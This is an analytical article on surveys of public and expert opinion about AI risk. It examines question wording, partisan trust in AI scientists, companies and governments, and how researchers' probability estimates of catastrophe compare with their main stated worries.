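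Ron Theusch, a truck driver from Minnesota, gave the Associated Press an answer much like those in the example. His number one concern was the loss of jobs, including his own, and he could picture self-driving trucks running the interstate around the clock. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, "where the robots came back and killed everybody", and said people relate to it. A pollster who asked him for one worry would have recorded only jobs.

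### Agreement bias, missing options and loaded wording

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, which survey researchers call agreement bias or acquiescence. If 20 out of 100 people agree with any statement at all and the other 80 split evenly on each statement, 60 will agree that AI makes them nervous, and 60 will also agree that it makes them feel calm.

Agreement bias affects any result that rests on a single statement. RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?* reported an Ipsos poll in which 63% of American adults agreed that products and services using AI make them nervous. Some of that 63% could be agreement bias, but we can't tell how much from the figure alone. Pollsters can guard against it by mixing statements for and against AI, as YouGov (2026) did in a poll for The Economist that ended on June 1. They can also have people choose between opposite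 answers instead of responding to a statement. In its February questionnaire, Pew Research Center (2026) asked whether AI would make personal information "more secure" or "less secure" and varied which answer came first.

Pew's questionnaire also offered "not sure" as an answer. In its poll, 63% said AI was moving too quickly, 19% said the pace was about right, 2% said too slowly and 16% were not sure. In AP-NORC's poll, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, leaving almost nobody undecided. The comparison is rough because the polls were seven months apart and worded slightly differently. Still, the share who think AI is moving too fast was nearly the same in both, which suggests that most people who choose "not sure" would otherwise say the pace is fine or too slow.

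A majority prefers caution in each of these polls, but its size depends partly on the alternatives pollsters offer. Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and 8 in 10 chose careful development. AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025) reported an Axios Harris poll in which 77% wanted companies to "take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time". That figure is hard to interpret because almost everyone wants companies to get it right. Quinnipiac offered four options for what AI companies should do, and 47% chose slowing down, while 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

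Organizations that campaign on AI risk also publish polls, and readers should check the wording of these polls most carefully. AIPI (2026), a poll from the AI Policy Institute, described government tests of whether AI models could help with "cyberattacks, bioweapons, nuclear attacks, or other dangerous uses" and then gave supporters' arguments. Respondents who have just heard this list will have those dangers in mind when they answer.

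A campaign group's poll may have an adequate sample even if it is weak in other ways. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute published, covered 2,000 adults, nearly as many as AP-NORC's poll. A campaign group's findings may also be right. Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

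### What people raise without prompting

High stated worry about an issue doesn't mean the issue is salient. Quinnipiac's interviewers raised the threat to human survival themselves. Pew came closer to measuring salience in February with an open-ended second question, but it asked which type of AI comes to mind first, not which risk.

The best evidence on salience is a year older and comes from Pew Research Center (2025), which found that far more Americans expect AI to erode than to improve people's ability to think creatively and form relationships. This theme was also the most common in the open answers from people who rated the risks as high, well ahead of doubts about human control. So a worry that few experts put first was common both when Pew asked about it directly and when people answered in their own words. The open answers exclude everyone who didn't rate the risks as high.

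Pollsters also have to sort open answers into categories, and their choice of categories can change the ranking. In the example of the ten people, a pollster who grouped lost privacy and fraud as "misuse of personal data" would report that as the top worry, at 60%.

An older study shows what people say when they reject extinction as a priority. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The research organization Rethink Priorities found that 59% of Americans agreed with it and 26% disagreed. It then put the statement to a new sample and asked people to explain their answers. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports that 31.2% of the new sample disagreed. The reasons they gave most often were:

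- Other priorities mattered more (36% of those who disagreed), with climate change a common example.
- AI would not cause extinction (23.4%).
- AI was not a threat yet (21.6%).

The most common objection was therefore about ranking, though some others rested on factual claims. One person wrote that AI was "just taking information and rewriting it", which was more natural to say in 2023 than it is now.

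The 36% is a share of the people who disagreed, and comes to only about 11% of the whole sample. The statement also compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so an obvious reply was that those were worse, and many people gave it. Rethink Priorities didn't analyze the explanations of people who agreed. All ten people in the example could have agreed with the statement while putting something else first.

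### Who differs from whom

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's June and July survey is the most useful for comparing groups because the same people answered questions about six areas. The table shows the percentage of each group who expected AI to have a negative effect over the next ten years.

| Area | All | Democrats | Republicans | Ages 18–29 | Ages 65+ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
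| Privacy and data security | 69 | 74 | 65 | 72 | 64 |
| Children's safety online | 61 | 66 | 57 | 66 | 57 |
| Jobs | 58 | 66 | 50 | 69 | 50 |
| Accuracy of online news | 51 | 57 | 45 | 63 | 43 |
| Environment | 48 | 58 | 37 | 67 | 35 |
| Education and skills | 40 | 46 | 33 | 51 | 29 |

Democrats are more pessimistic than Republicans about all six areas, with the biggest gap over the environment, but the two parties rank the areas in almost the same order. AP-NORC found a similar pattern. Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to say AI was developing too quickly (76% against 54%), yet similar shares of both parties gave high ratings to human control and protecting workers. The environment mattered more to Democrats, while growing the economy and competing with China mattered more to Republicans.

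Age changes the order more than party does. The environment comes fifth among people over 65 but third among people under 30, just behind jobs. Annenberg interviewed only 213 people under 30, so gaps of a few points within that group are unreliable, but the 32-point gap between young and old on the environment is too large to dismiss. Rethink Priorities found a related pattern in 2023. Among those who rejected the extinction statement, 43.3% of younger people cited other priorities, compared with 27.8% of older people.

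Few of these pollsters published separate results for men and women, so differences between them are harder to trace. Fox News found women more likely than men to want slower development, which suggests caution but doesn't show which risk they put first.

People also seem to worry about jobs in general more than about their own. In Annenberg's spring survey, 29% were very or somewhat worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. That figure was low partly because 30% of the sample weren't working. It was 44% among people aged 30 to 49.

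### What changed between 2023 and 2026

On Pew's longest-running question, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life in 2023, and the share was the same in 2026. It was 37% in 2021, although Pew Research Center (2026) notes that the 2021 question used different wording.

The total held steady, but some age groups moved in opposite directions. Among adults under 30, the share who were more concerned rose from 42% to 55% over those three years. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Young people have also become more pessimistic about work. In 2026, 73% of them expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 61% in 2024. Gallup (2026) likewise found that Americans, especially young adults, had become less favorable toward AI after two years of improving attitudes.

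On other questions, people seem to have become more likely to expect harm. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported that 55% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points in a year. The September figure was 53%. In one of Rethink Priorities' early surveys, 48% leaned toward thinking AI would do more good than harm, and 31% leaned toward more harm than good. The questions differ, so the size of the change is uncertain.

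A party gap also seems to have opened. According to WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's short report on a YouGov survey, 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans believed AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. By September 2026, Democrats were far more likely than Republicans to call the risks of AI very serious. Those are different questions too, but Pew found the same change when it repeated a question. In 2024, the parties were equally doubtful that companies would develop AI responsibly, but in 2026 Democrats were 12 points more doubtful.

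The fastest change was in opposition to new data centers in people's own area, which rose from 49% to 61% in the four months between Annenberg's two surveys. Most respondents took part in both surveys, so a different mix of people is unlikely to explain the rise. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country hardly changed over the same period.

These results don't show whether fear of extinction has grown. The 59% who agreed with the 2023 statement said the risk should be a global priority, while the 73% in 2026 said they were concerned about it, and a person could easily say one without the other.

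### One order of priorities or several

The American public appears to rank AI risks in several different orders, parts of which are more consistent than others. Privacy ranked above jobs in both the Annenberg and Fox News polls, and among both Democrats and Republicans. Extinction's rank is much less certain, because it depends heavily on how the question is asked, and the pollsters who asked people to rate privacy and jobs mostly left extinction out.

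Many people may not have a fixed ranking of AI risks. Among people who answered both Annenberg surveys, views of AI's overall impact on the country had a correlation of 0.64 between the two, where 1 would mean that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. Those views were real but only fairly stable, and people have probably thought even less about how fraud compares with extinction.

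A pollster could test this by asking about extinction, job loss, privacy and fraud in one survey and randomly splitting the sample into three groups. One group would rate all four risks, another would pick one, and the third would answer in their own words before seeing any list. If extinction came first in one group and last in another, the difference would be due to how the question was asked. For now, politicians claim more than people said if they cite the 73% as proof that the public puts extinction first, or the low share of unprompted answers as proof that the public doesn't care about extinction.

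## Surveys of trust in AI scientists, companies and governments

A person can fear losing control of AI without trusting anyone who warns about it, so polls on concern about AI provide little evidence of how the public regards AI experts. Surveys of trust provide more direct evidence, but most measure trust in a broad group, such as "AI scientists" or "the leaders of AI companies", and few cover what people would trust that group to do.

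### How Americans rate AI scientists

The most detailed measurements come from *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (Walter, Ophir and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed a national panel of American adults recruited at random (a probability sample). The panel answered questions about climate science in November 2023 (1,538 people), and about AI science and science in general in February 2024 (1,555) and February 2025 (1,716).

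Respondents scored each field on 13 statements, which the researchers group into five factors. Scores run from 1 to 5, and higher is always more favorable, so a low score on "create unintended consequences" means people think the scientists do create them.

| Factor | Statement | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credibility | Are competent | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
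| Credibility | Are trustworthy | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Credibility | Share my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 |
| Prudence | Feel superior to others | 2.70 | 2.75 | 3.05 |
| Prudence | Create unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 |
| Prudence | Do whatever it takes to get grants or publish | 2.80 | 2.91 | 3.12 |
| Unbiasedness | Reach unbiased conclusions in their area | 2.79 | 3.24 | 3.31 |
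| Unbiasedness | Overcome human and political biases | 2.77 | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| Self-correction | Peer review catches mistakes | 3.22 | 3.37 | 3.22 |
| Self-correction | Take responsibility for mistakes | 2.85 | 2.96 | 2.90 |
| Self-correction | Act to prevent fraud | 3.11 | 3.17 | 3.19 |
| Benefit | Findings benefit the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 |
| Benefit | Findings benefit people like me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 |

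AI scientists scored lower than scientists in general on all 13 statements. Their overall rating didn't change significantly between 2024 and 2025, even though more people had started using AI, so unfamiliarity is probably not the main reason for their lower scores.

People gave AI scientists their best score for competence and nearly their worst for sharing the respondent's values. This comparison is the most useful one for the question of who should rank AI risks. The pattern would fit someone who accepts an AI scientist's estimate of how likely a disaster is, but wouldn't let the same scientist decide how much it matters compared with lost jobs. The scores for scientists in general follow the same pattern, with a smaller gap between competence and values (0.72 points, against 0.98 for AI scientists).

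An earlier result from the same panel supports the same conclusion. In February 2024, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2024) asked how much people trusted various scientists to act in the best interest of "people like you". About 12% trusted AI scientists a great deal or a lot, compared with more than a third for medical scientists, for climate scientists and for scientists in general.

### What the worry about unintended consequences explains

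Walter and colleagues attribute the low rating of AI scientists mainly to one part of the prudence factor, the belief that AI science causes unintended consequences. AI scientists got their worst score on this item in both years. They scored nearly the same as scientists in general on the other two prudence statements, so people don't seem to think AI researchers are unusually arrogant or eager for grants.

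The explanation is only partly convincing, because people doubt AI scientists' motives and usefulness about as much as their prudence. The gap between AI scientists and scientists in general was slightly wider on trustworthiness (0.59) and on benefit to people like the respondent (0.54) than on unintended consequences (0.52). The gap was widest on unintended consequences only in the comparison with climate scientists, where it exceeded the gap on trustworthiness by just 0.01.

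The statement about consequences is also ambiguous. An AI safety researcher would agree that AI science has unintended consequences, and so would a reader who took the researcher's warnings seriously. Unlike a low score for trustworthiness, the low score on this statement could therefore come partly from people who believe the experts.

People may expect good unintended outcomes from AI as well as bad ones. In *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025. 69.5% expected AI in science and technology to have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7% expected valuable ones, so at least a fifth must have expected both.

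### Whether the subject has become partisan

In the United States, political views strongly predict what people think of climate scientists, but only weakly predict what they think of AI scientists. On the five-point scale, liberals rated climate science 1.32 points higher than conservatives did, and science in general 0.85 points higher. For AI science, the gap was 0.48 points in 2024 and 0.28 in 2025. In 2025, ideology accounted for 31% of the variation in views of climate science, 17% for science in general, and 2% for AI science.

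The news people follow also made much less difference to their views of AI science than of climate science. Dror Walter, the lead researcher, concluded in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General* that AI "has not been politicized in the U.S., at least not yet".

Those data end in February 2025. Eight months later, Eom and colleagues still found almost no party difference over risk, with 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considering AI very or extremely risky for society. But they found that the parties differ on whether scientists keep the public's interests in mind.

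Opinions of institutions have changed more. Pew's February 2026 survey repeated a 2024 question about whether the US government could regulate AI effectively. Gottfried and colleagues report that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while the share of Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. In both years, the party that held the White House was more confident. Doubt about companies shifted in the same direction, falling from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rising from 59% to 65% among Democrats, while the national figure stayed at 59%.

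By March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office, Republicans had overtaken Democrats in trusting the US to regulate AI. In a Pew survey that The Next Web (2026) cites, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats had at least some trust.

Opinions of some AI companies have also become partisan. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in May 2026. The gap was 1 point for Anthropic, which had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

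Opinion of AI science may be moving the same way. In February 2025, liberals still viewed it more favorably than conservatives did, but the gap had shrunk by 0.2 points in a year. If the gap kept shrinking as Democrats lost confidence in AI companies, conservatives could now view AI science more favorably than liberals do, although only a new wave of the survey could confirm that.

### Trust in company leaders

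Leaders of AI companies get low trust ratings in nearly every poll. In September 2026, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in them, 29% had not much and only 3% had a lot, according to a Quinnipiac University poll. Hale (2026) reported in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* that three in five Britons had a negative opinion of AI companies, but YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?* shows that Britons like tobacco and gambling firms far less.

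In August 2026, CNBC and Generation Lab polled just over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 on whom they trusted to act responsibly on AI. According to *Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026), 81% said they didn't trust Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir. The figure was 71% for Mark Zuckerberg and 69% for Sam Altman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella was the most trusted of the nine executives in the poll, at 35%.

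Many people know little about the executives, so "hate" is too strong a word for those figures. In a poll that the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2026) published in January, 26% viewed Altman favorably, 30% viewed him unfavorably, and 44% had no opinion or didn't know. Only 18% had no opinion of Zuckerberg, and 49% viewed him unfavorably. Someone who has never heard of an executive can sensibly answer "don't trust" without holding anything against them. The two polls covered different age groups and asked different questions, so comparing them can't show how much of the distrust comes from unfamiliarity.

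AI scientists scored close to the midpoint on trustworthiness, and 74% of people distrust company leaders. These results don't necessarily mean that people trust the scientists more, because the questions had different answer scales. In Annenberg's question about acting in people's best interest, a third of respondents chose "a moderate amount" of trust in AI scientists. Quinnipiac's respondents had no such middle option.

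### University researchers and company researchers

Walter and colleagues asked only about "AI scientists", which respondents could have taken to mean professors who study AI or engineers who build it for companies. These groups have different reasons to speak up or keep quiet. If the public trusts professors but not company engineers, an open letter from professors might carry weight that a company's blog post would not. Since the best-known people in AI run companies, some of the distrust that people express toward AI scientists may be aimed at the industry.

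The closest evidence on whether people trust university AI scientists more than company ones is about funding. Eom and colleagues found that 52% of Americans supported industry funding for AI research and 47% supported federal funding. Republicans preferred industry money by 8 points and Democrats by about 2. If people thought company money corrupted AI research, one would expect the opposite. However, a person might prefer industry funding because it doesn't come out of their taxes, and still trust a university scientist's findings more. So the result gives no reason to assume that people trust professors more, but it doesn't rule that out.

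A pollster could test this cheaply by randomly assigning half the sample to questions about "AI scientists at universities" and the other half to the same questions about "AI scientists at companies". *Public perception of scientists* has already used an experiment to study how scientists' personal, partisan and professional characteristics affect what people think of them, though it covered science in general.

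### Whom people want to write the rules

Deciding who governs AI means choosing between groups, but trust questions cover only one group at a time. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) studied that choice with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, with at least 2,000 in each country.

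Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. A proposal had three features:

- Its aim was either people's safety or technological innovation.
- Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it.
- It would apply at either the national or the international level.

One pair might contain a national safety rule written by firms and an international innovation rule written by governments. A single choice between them doesn't show which feature mattered. But over 128,151 pairs, the other features average out, so the researchers can compare how often people chose proposals with and without a given feature.

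People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. They preferred governments to firms, and international to national rules, by only around 3 points.

These figures understate how strongly people felt, because the two proposals in a pair often shared a feature. When both came from governments, for example, people had to choose a government proposal whatever they thought of governments. About 43% of pairs matched on any given feature. In pairs that differed on the relevant feature, people picked safety about 60% of the time, a clear preference, and governments about 53% of the time, which is close to an even split.

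The small lead for governments also varied by country. People favored governments in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States, most strongly in China. Brazilians slightly preferred firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Across all seven countries, people favored governments for policing and warfare but had no clear preference for the workplace. The preference for governments was 3 to 4 points stronger on the second and third topics people considered than on the first, which suggests that they had almost no preference when they started.

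Well-educated, well-paid managers and professionals preferred governments more strongly than other people did, but cared less about putting safety ahead of innovation. Many AI researchers and officials belong to that group, so they could easily misjudge what others want.

The experiment leaves an important gap in the evidence on experts' authority because respondents could choose governments or firms, but not independent scientists, a citizens' panel or a mixture. Respondents who chose governments may have wanted democratic control, or may only have opposed control by firms.

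### When people trust none of the candidates

Americans lean toward government in the conjoint experiment, yet more of them lack confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI (67%) than in companies' willingness to develop it responsibly (59%). These views are compatible, since someone can expect the government to regulate AI badly and still think it is the government's job.

The Pew figures also imply that at least 26% of Americans lack confidence in both government and companies. Changing the party in power wouldn't obviously help, since Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers* found that 23% trusted Democrats more on AI, 25% trusted Republicans more, and a majority trusted neither or didn't know. People don't want AI itself in charge either, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which surveyed 5,154 adults in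 the summer of 2026.

Part of this distrust comes from how the questions are worded. In Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, 44% of Americans trusted "the U.S." at least somewhat to regulate AI, and 47% had little or no trust. That 47% is well below the 67% who lacked confidence in "the U.S. government", and people may well feel warmer toward their country than toward its government. AI companies' reputations also differ. Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th in the Axios Harris ranking of the reputations of 100 well-known companies.

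When people have little trust in anyone involved, they seem to want checks on whoever is in charge, such as the independent safety standards that most of Quinnipiac's respondents supported. Relying on an outside test takes less faith in a company than relying on its promise, since anyone can see whether the company passed. But the standards body that writes the test needs people who understand the systems, and some of them will come from the companies or hope to work there later. People who distrust the industry can therefore come to distrust the body that was meant to check it.

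Despite their low trust in AI scientists, people still want science to be part of the discussion. Eom and colleagues asked how public debate about AI policy should be divided, and on average people gave 57% of it to the science and 42% to the public's values. The share for science is larger than one might expect given that low trust, but it still leaves a large part of the debate that scientists can't settle.

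### From low trust to low legitimacy

An institution can have the right to decide even when people don't trust it. Pew found that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose by 20 percentage points between 2024 and 2026, while Republicans became more confident. Congress had the same right to pass a law on AI in both years. If legitimacy depended on trust, a change of president would have made the same law less legitimate for Democrats and more legitimate for Republicans.

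Low trust can still be a sign that something is wrong, because people may have good reasons for it. In the Tech Oversight poll, 42% said that events like a White House dinner for technology executives let companies exert undue influence on policymakers. If the companies do have undue influence, that counts against letting them set priorities, regardless of how many people notice it. Anthropic ranks high, but it has no less of a financial interest than OpenAI in which AI rules governments adopt.

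Another argument for taking trust seriously is practical. Lundgren and Tallberg argue that people are more likely to comply with rules that match their preferences, and that such rules last longer. This is plausible, but their experiment recorded preferences at one point in time and didn't measure compliance. The argument also concerns whether rules will work rather than whether they are legitimate, and an unpopular rule can be legitimate.

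General trust is a poor predictor of what people will support. In the seven-country survey, seeing AI as a high risk predicted whether someone wanted it regulated, but trust in government and trust in technology firms did not. Views of AI scientists and ideology together accounted for only 20% of the variation in support for federal funding of AI research in 2025, compared with 46% for science in general.

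Quinnipiac's results suggest that trust also matters less than expected for whether people share a worry. Since 74% of respondents had little or no trust in AI company leaders and 73% were concerned about human survival, at least 47% must have both distrusted the leaders and had a fear that some of those leaders have voiced. These respondents may have got it from independent scientists, films or the news, and the poll can't show whether any leader's warning made a difference.

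In November 2026, YouGov asked Americans how trustworthy the leaders of major AI companies are "in general". The question did not specify what a leader is saying or what they stand to gain by saying it. Someone who generally distrusts AI executives might still believe one who admits that the company's product is dangerous, because the admission could reduce sales. Someone else might take the same admission as a boast about the product's power.

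## Surveys of AI researchers and how they compare with the public

Someone deciding whether to believe an AI executive's warning about extinction might reasonably ask whether other people in the field agree. AI researchers answered different questions about this in two large surveys, so the results conflict less than they seem to. In one survey, about 3% named existential risk as their main worry. In the other, the typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5% or more.

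### What worries researchers most

In June and July 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) invited 99,516 researchers who had published AI papers to take their survey. About 7.6% started it, and the team analyzed 4,260 completed questionnaires. The respondents worked in 92 countries; 77% were at universities or research organizations, and 81% were men.

A total of 3,718 people answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words. The team sorted the answers by hand into about 50 categories, placing each answer in up to three. The table shows twelve of the categories.

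| Main worry | Share of answers |
| --- | --- |
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Inequality | 3.8% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |

O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% figure for existential risk as a corrective to the attention it gets in the media and in policy. The figure does show that few researchers put extinction first. It does not prove that they dismiss the risk, because answers were split among so many categories that every worry got a small share, and existential risk was only just behind inequality, privacy and bias.

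The categories also separate related worries. Existential risk, alignment and control, superintelligent or sentient systems, unspecified safety fears and human disempowerment together make up at most 12%. The "malicious use" category could cover anything from scams to engineered viruses. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote for RAI UK that few of the people worried about misuse described specific cases, so some of them may have had catastrophes in mind.

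Researchers' main worries varied with what they expected from the technology. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match people at most intellectual tasks, is inevitable. Of those, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think AGI was inevitable. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. Researchers who worked for companies were about as likely as others to name existential risk.

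In up to 9% of answers, researchers worried about who controls AI, citing concentrated power, the profit motive or the conduct of technology companies. That is slightly more than the share about existential risk and alignment combined. It fits with the majority view that industry has too big a role in setting research priorities.

### Asking for a probability

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey that produced the much-quoted 5% figure. In the fall of 2023, the research organization AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15% of those contacted) took part. Each respondent answered one of three versions of a question about the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment.

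| What would cause the disaster | Median estimate | Mean estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. Depending on the question's wording, 41% to 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more.

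These numbers are inconsistent. Extinction caused by losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because losing control is only one way those advances could cause extinction. Yet the people who read the narrower question gave a median twice as high. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so the wording probably caused much of the difference, perhaps by bringing a particular disaster to mind.

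Researchers' forecasts of AI progress were also inconsistent. They gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116, although the two questions are nearly the same. They also greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, giving AI an even chance of proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals within 22 years. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) cites the collection of AI results in mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, less than three years into that period. Expertise in building AI evidently doesn't guarantee accurate forecasts even of AI's abilities, and predicting its effects on society is harder.

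### The argument over method

O'Donovan and colleagues object that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and that its focus on probabilities hides how much the researchers differ. They also point out that the organization behind the survey concentrates on existential risk.

Other researchers have made similar complaints. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he read the questions and declined to take part. To answer some of them, respondents had to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face criticized AI Impacts for leaving out conferences on AI ethics.

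Katja Grace, who led the survey, defends it in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation didn't mention risk, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have left because of the questions about extinction. Her best evidence is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. The result therefore can't be due to people who already cared about the subject.

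Grace also criticizes the UCL survey for its response rate, which she puts at 4%, and for reporting no effort to measure how non-respondents differed. The 4% counts only the questionnaires that the UCL team analyzed. AI Impacts' rate of 15% counts everyone who started its survey, and on that basis UCL's rate was 7.6%, still only about half as high. AI Impacts also paid its respondents to reduce this problem.

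The AI Impacts survey has the better sample, but O'Donovan and colleagues are right that its headline number, 5%, can mislead. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how they were asked. Grace doubts that AI researchers would be so inconsistent, but even a much smaller error would make the 5% useless for comparing extinction with other dangers by expected harm. The survey is better evidence that many researchers do not rule out extinction.

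### What risk specialists expect

Saeri and colleagues asked a Delphi panel of 272 experts about many risks at once, in three rounds between September and November 2025. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, an expert spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. An expert who put 15 points on "catastrophic" gave a 15% chance of catastrophe by 2030, and the researchers averaged these figures across the panel.

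Anonymity stops people from deferring to a famous name, and the chance to revise lets them correct misunderstandings. The method can't correct a bias that most of the panel shares, so the choice of members matters a great deal. Saeri and colleagues wanted people who know about identifying, assessing or addressing harm from AI. Members needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. The team recruited them through direct invitations, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form.

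The resulting panel included policy advisers and governance specialists as well as AI researchers. They came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's members may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own subjects.

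Without new safeguards, the panel estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities, such as deceiving people or designing weapons, would cause a catastrophe within five years. It put the chance at 21.0% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the concentration of power and 12.8% for false information. Forecasters in other studies have given far lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger disasters, such as one that kills 800 million people.

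The specialists also disagreed about which risks to put first. When all of them chose their top three concerns from the full list, the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth in this vote but twentieth for severity, perhaps because the specialists care about something the severity scale didn't measure.

### How both pictures can be true

Like the public, researchers give very different answers when asked to rate every danger than when asked to name their main worry. In the AI Impacts survey, 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Less than a year later, under 9% of the UCL respondents named misinformation as their main worry. A researcher could likewise give extinction a 5% chance, consider that risk far too high, and still worry most about the deepfakes they see every week.

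The studies also asked about different disasters. In the Delphi study, a large enough financial loss counted as a catastrophe, so someone could agree with the panel about all 18 risks it put above 10% and still think the chance of extinction was close to zero.

The studies also recruited different people. UCL and AI Impacts invited people who had published AI research of any kind, including many who had never worked on risk, while the Delphi panel consisted of people who had worked on it. The two groups were therefore probably not equally worried.

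Many AI researchers share the most vocal experts' view that the danger is serious, but few share their view that extinction should be the top priority. The AI Impacts results show the same split. Respondents read an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that advanced AI may do exactly what people ask for rather than what they want. Fifty-four percent called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but respondents generally didn't think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

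In the same survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. That result is easy to misuse because the questionnaire defined safety research broadly, to include making models easier to interpret and studying how to spread AI's benefits. Some respondents also saw work on bias listed as an example, and their answers were about the same.

### Benefits divide experts and the public more than harms do

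The UCL team reused questions from a 2023 Office for National Statistics survey to compare researchers with the British public. Asked to pick AI's negative effects from a list, both groups chose the same three most often: disinformation, use of people's data without consent, and cybercrime. The public's fourth most common choice was worse customer service, while the researchers' was less social contact.

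Researchers and the public differed much more about benefits. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI couldn't have a positive effect on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. Among researchers, 87% said the benefits outweigh or balance the risks, compared with 57% of the public. The comparison is rough, since the researchers were from around the world and answered a year later, but the UCL team found no substantial differences between British researchers and the rest.

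The gap is just as wide in the United States. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared about 1,000 US-based experts with 5,410 American adults, whom Pew surveyed in August 2024.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| AI will have a positive effect on how people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
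| AI will have a positive effect on the economy | 69% | 21% |
| AI will benefit me personally | 76% | 24% |
| AI will harm me personally | 15% | 43% |
| More concerned than excited about AI | 15% | 51% |

Experts may be right that they will benefit from AI, because many of them earn their living from it. Selection could also make experts more optimistic than the public. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Pew's Eileen Yam agreed that people who expected AI to do harm might have left the field. She also noted that a third of the public weren't sure whether AI would help or harm them, and compared them to undecided voters.

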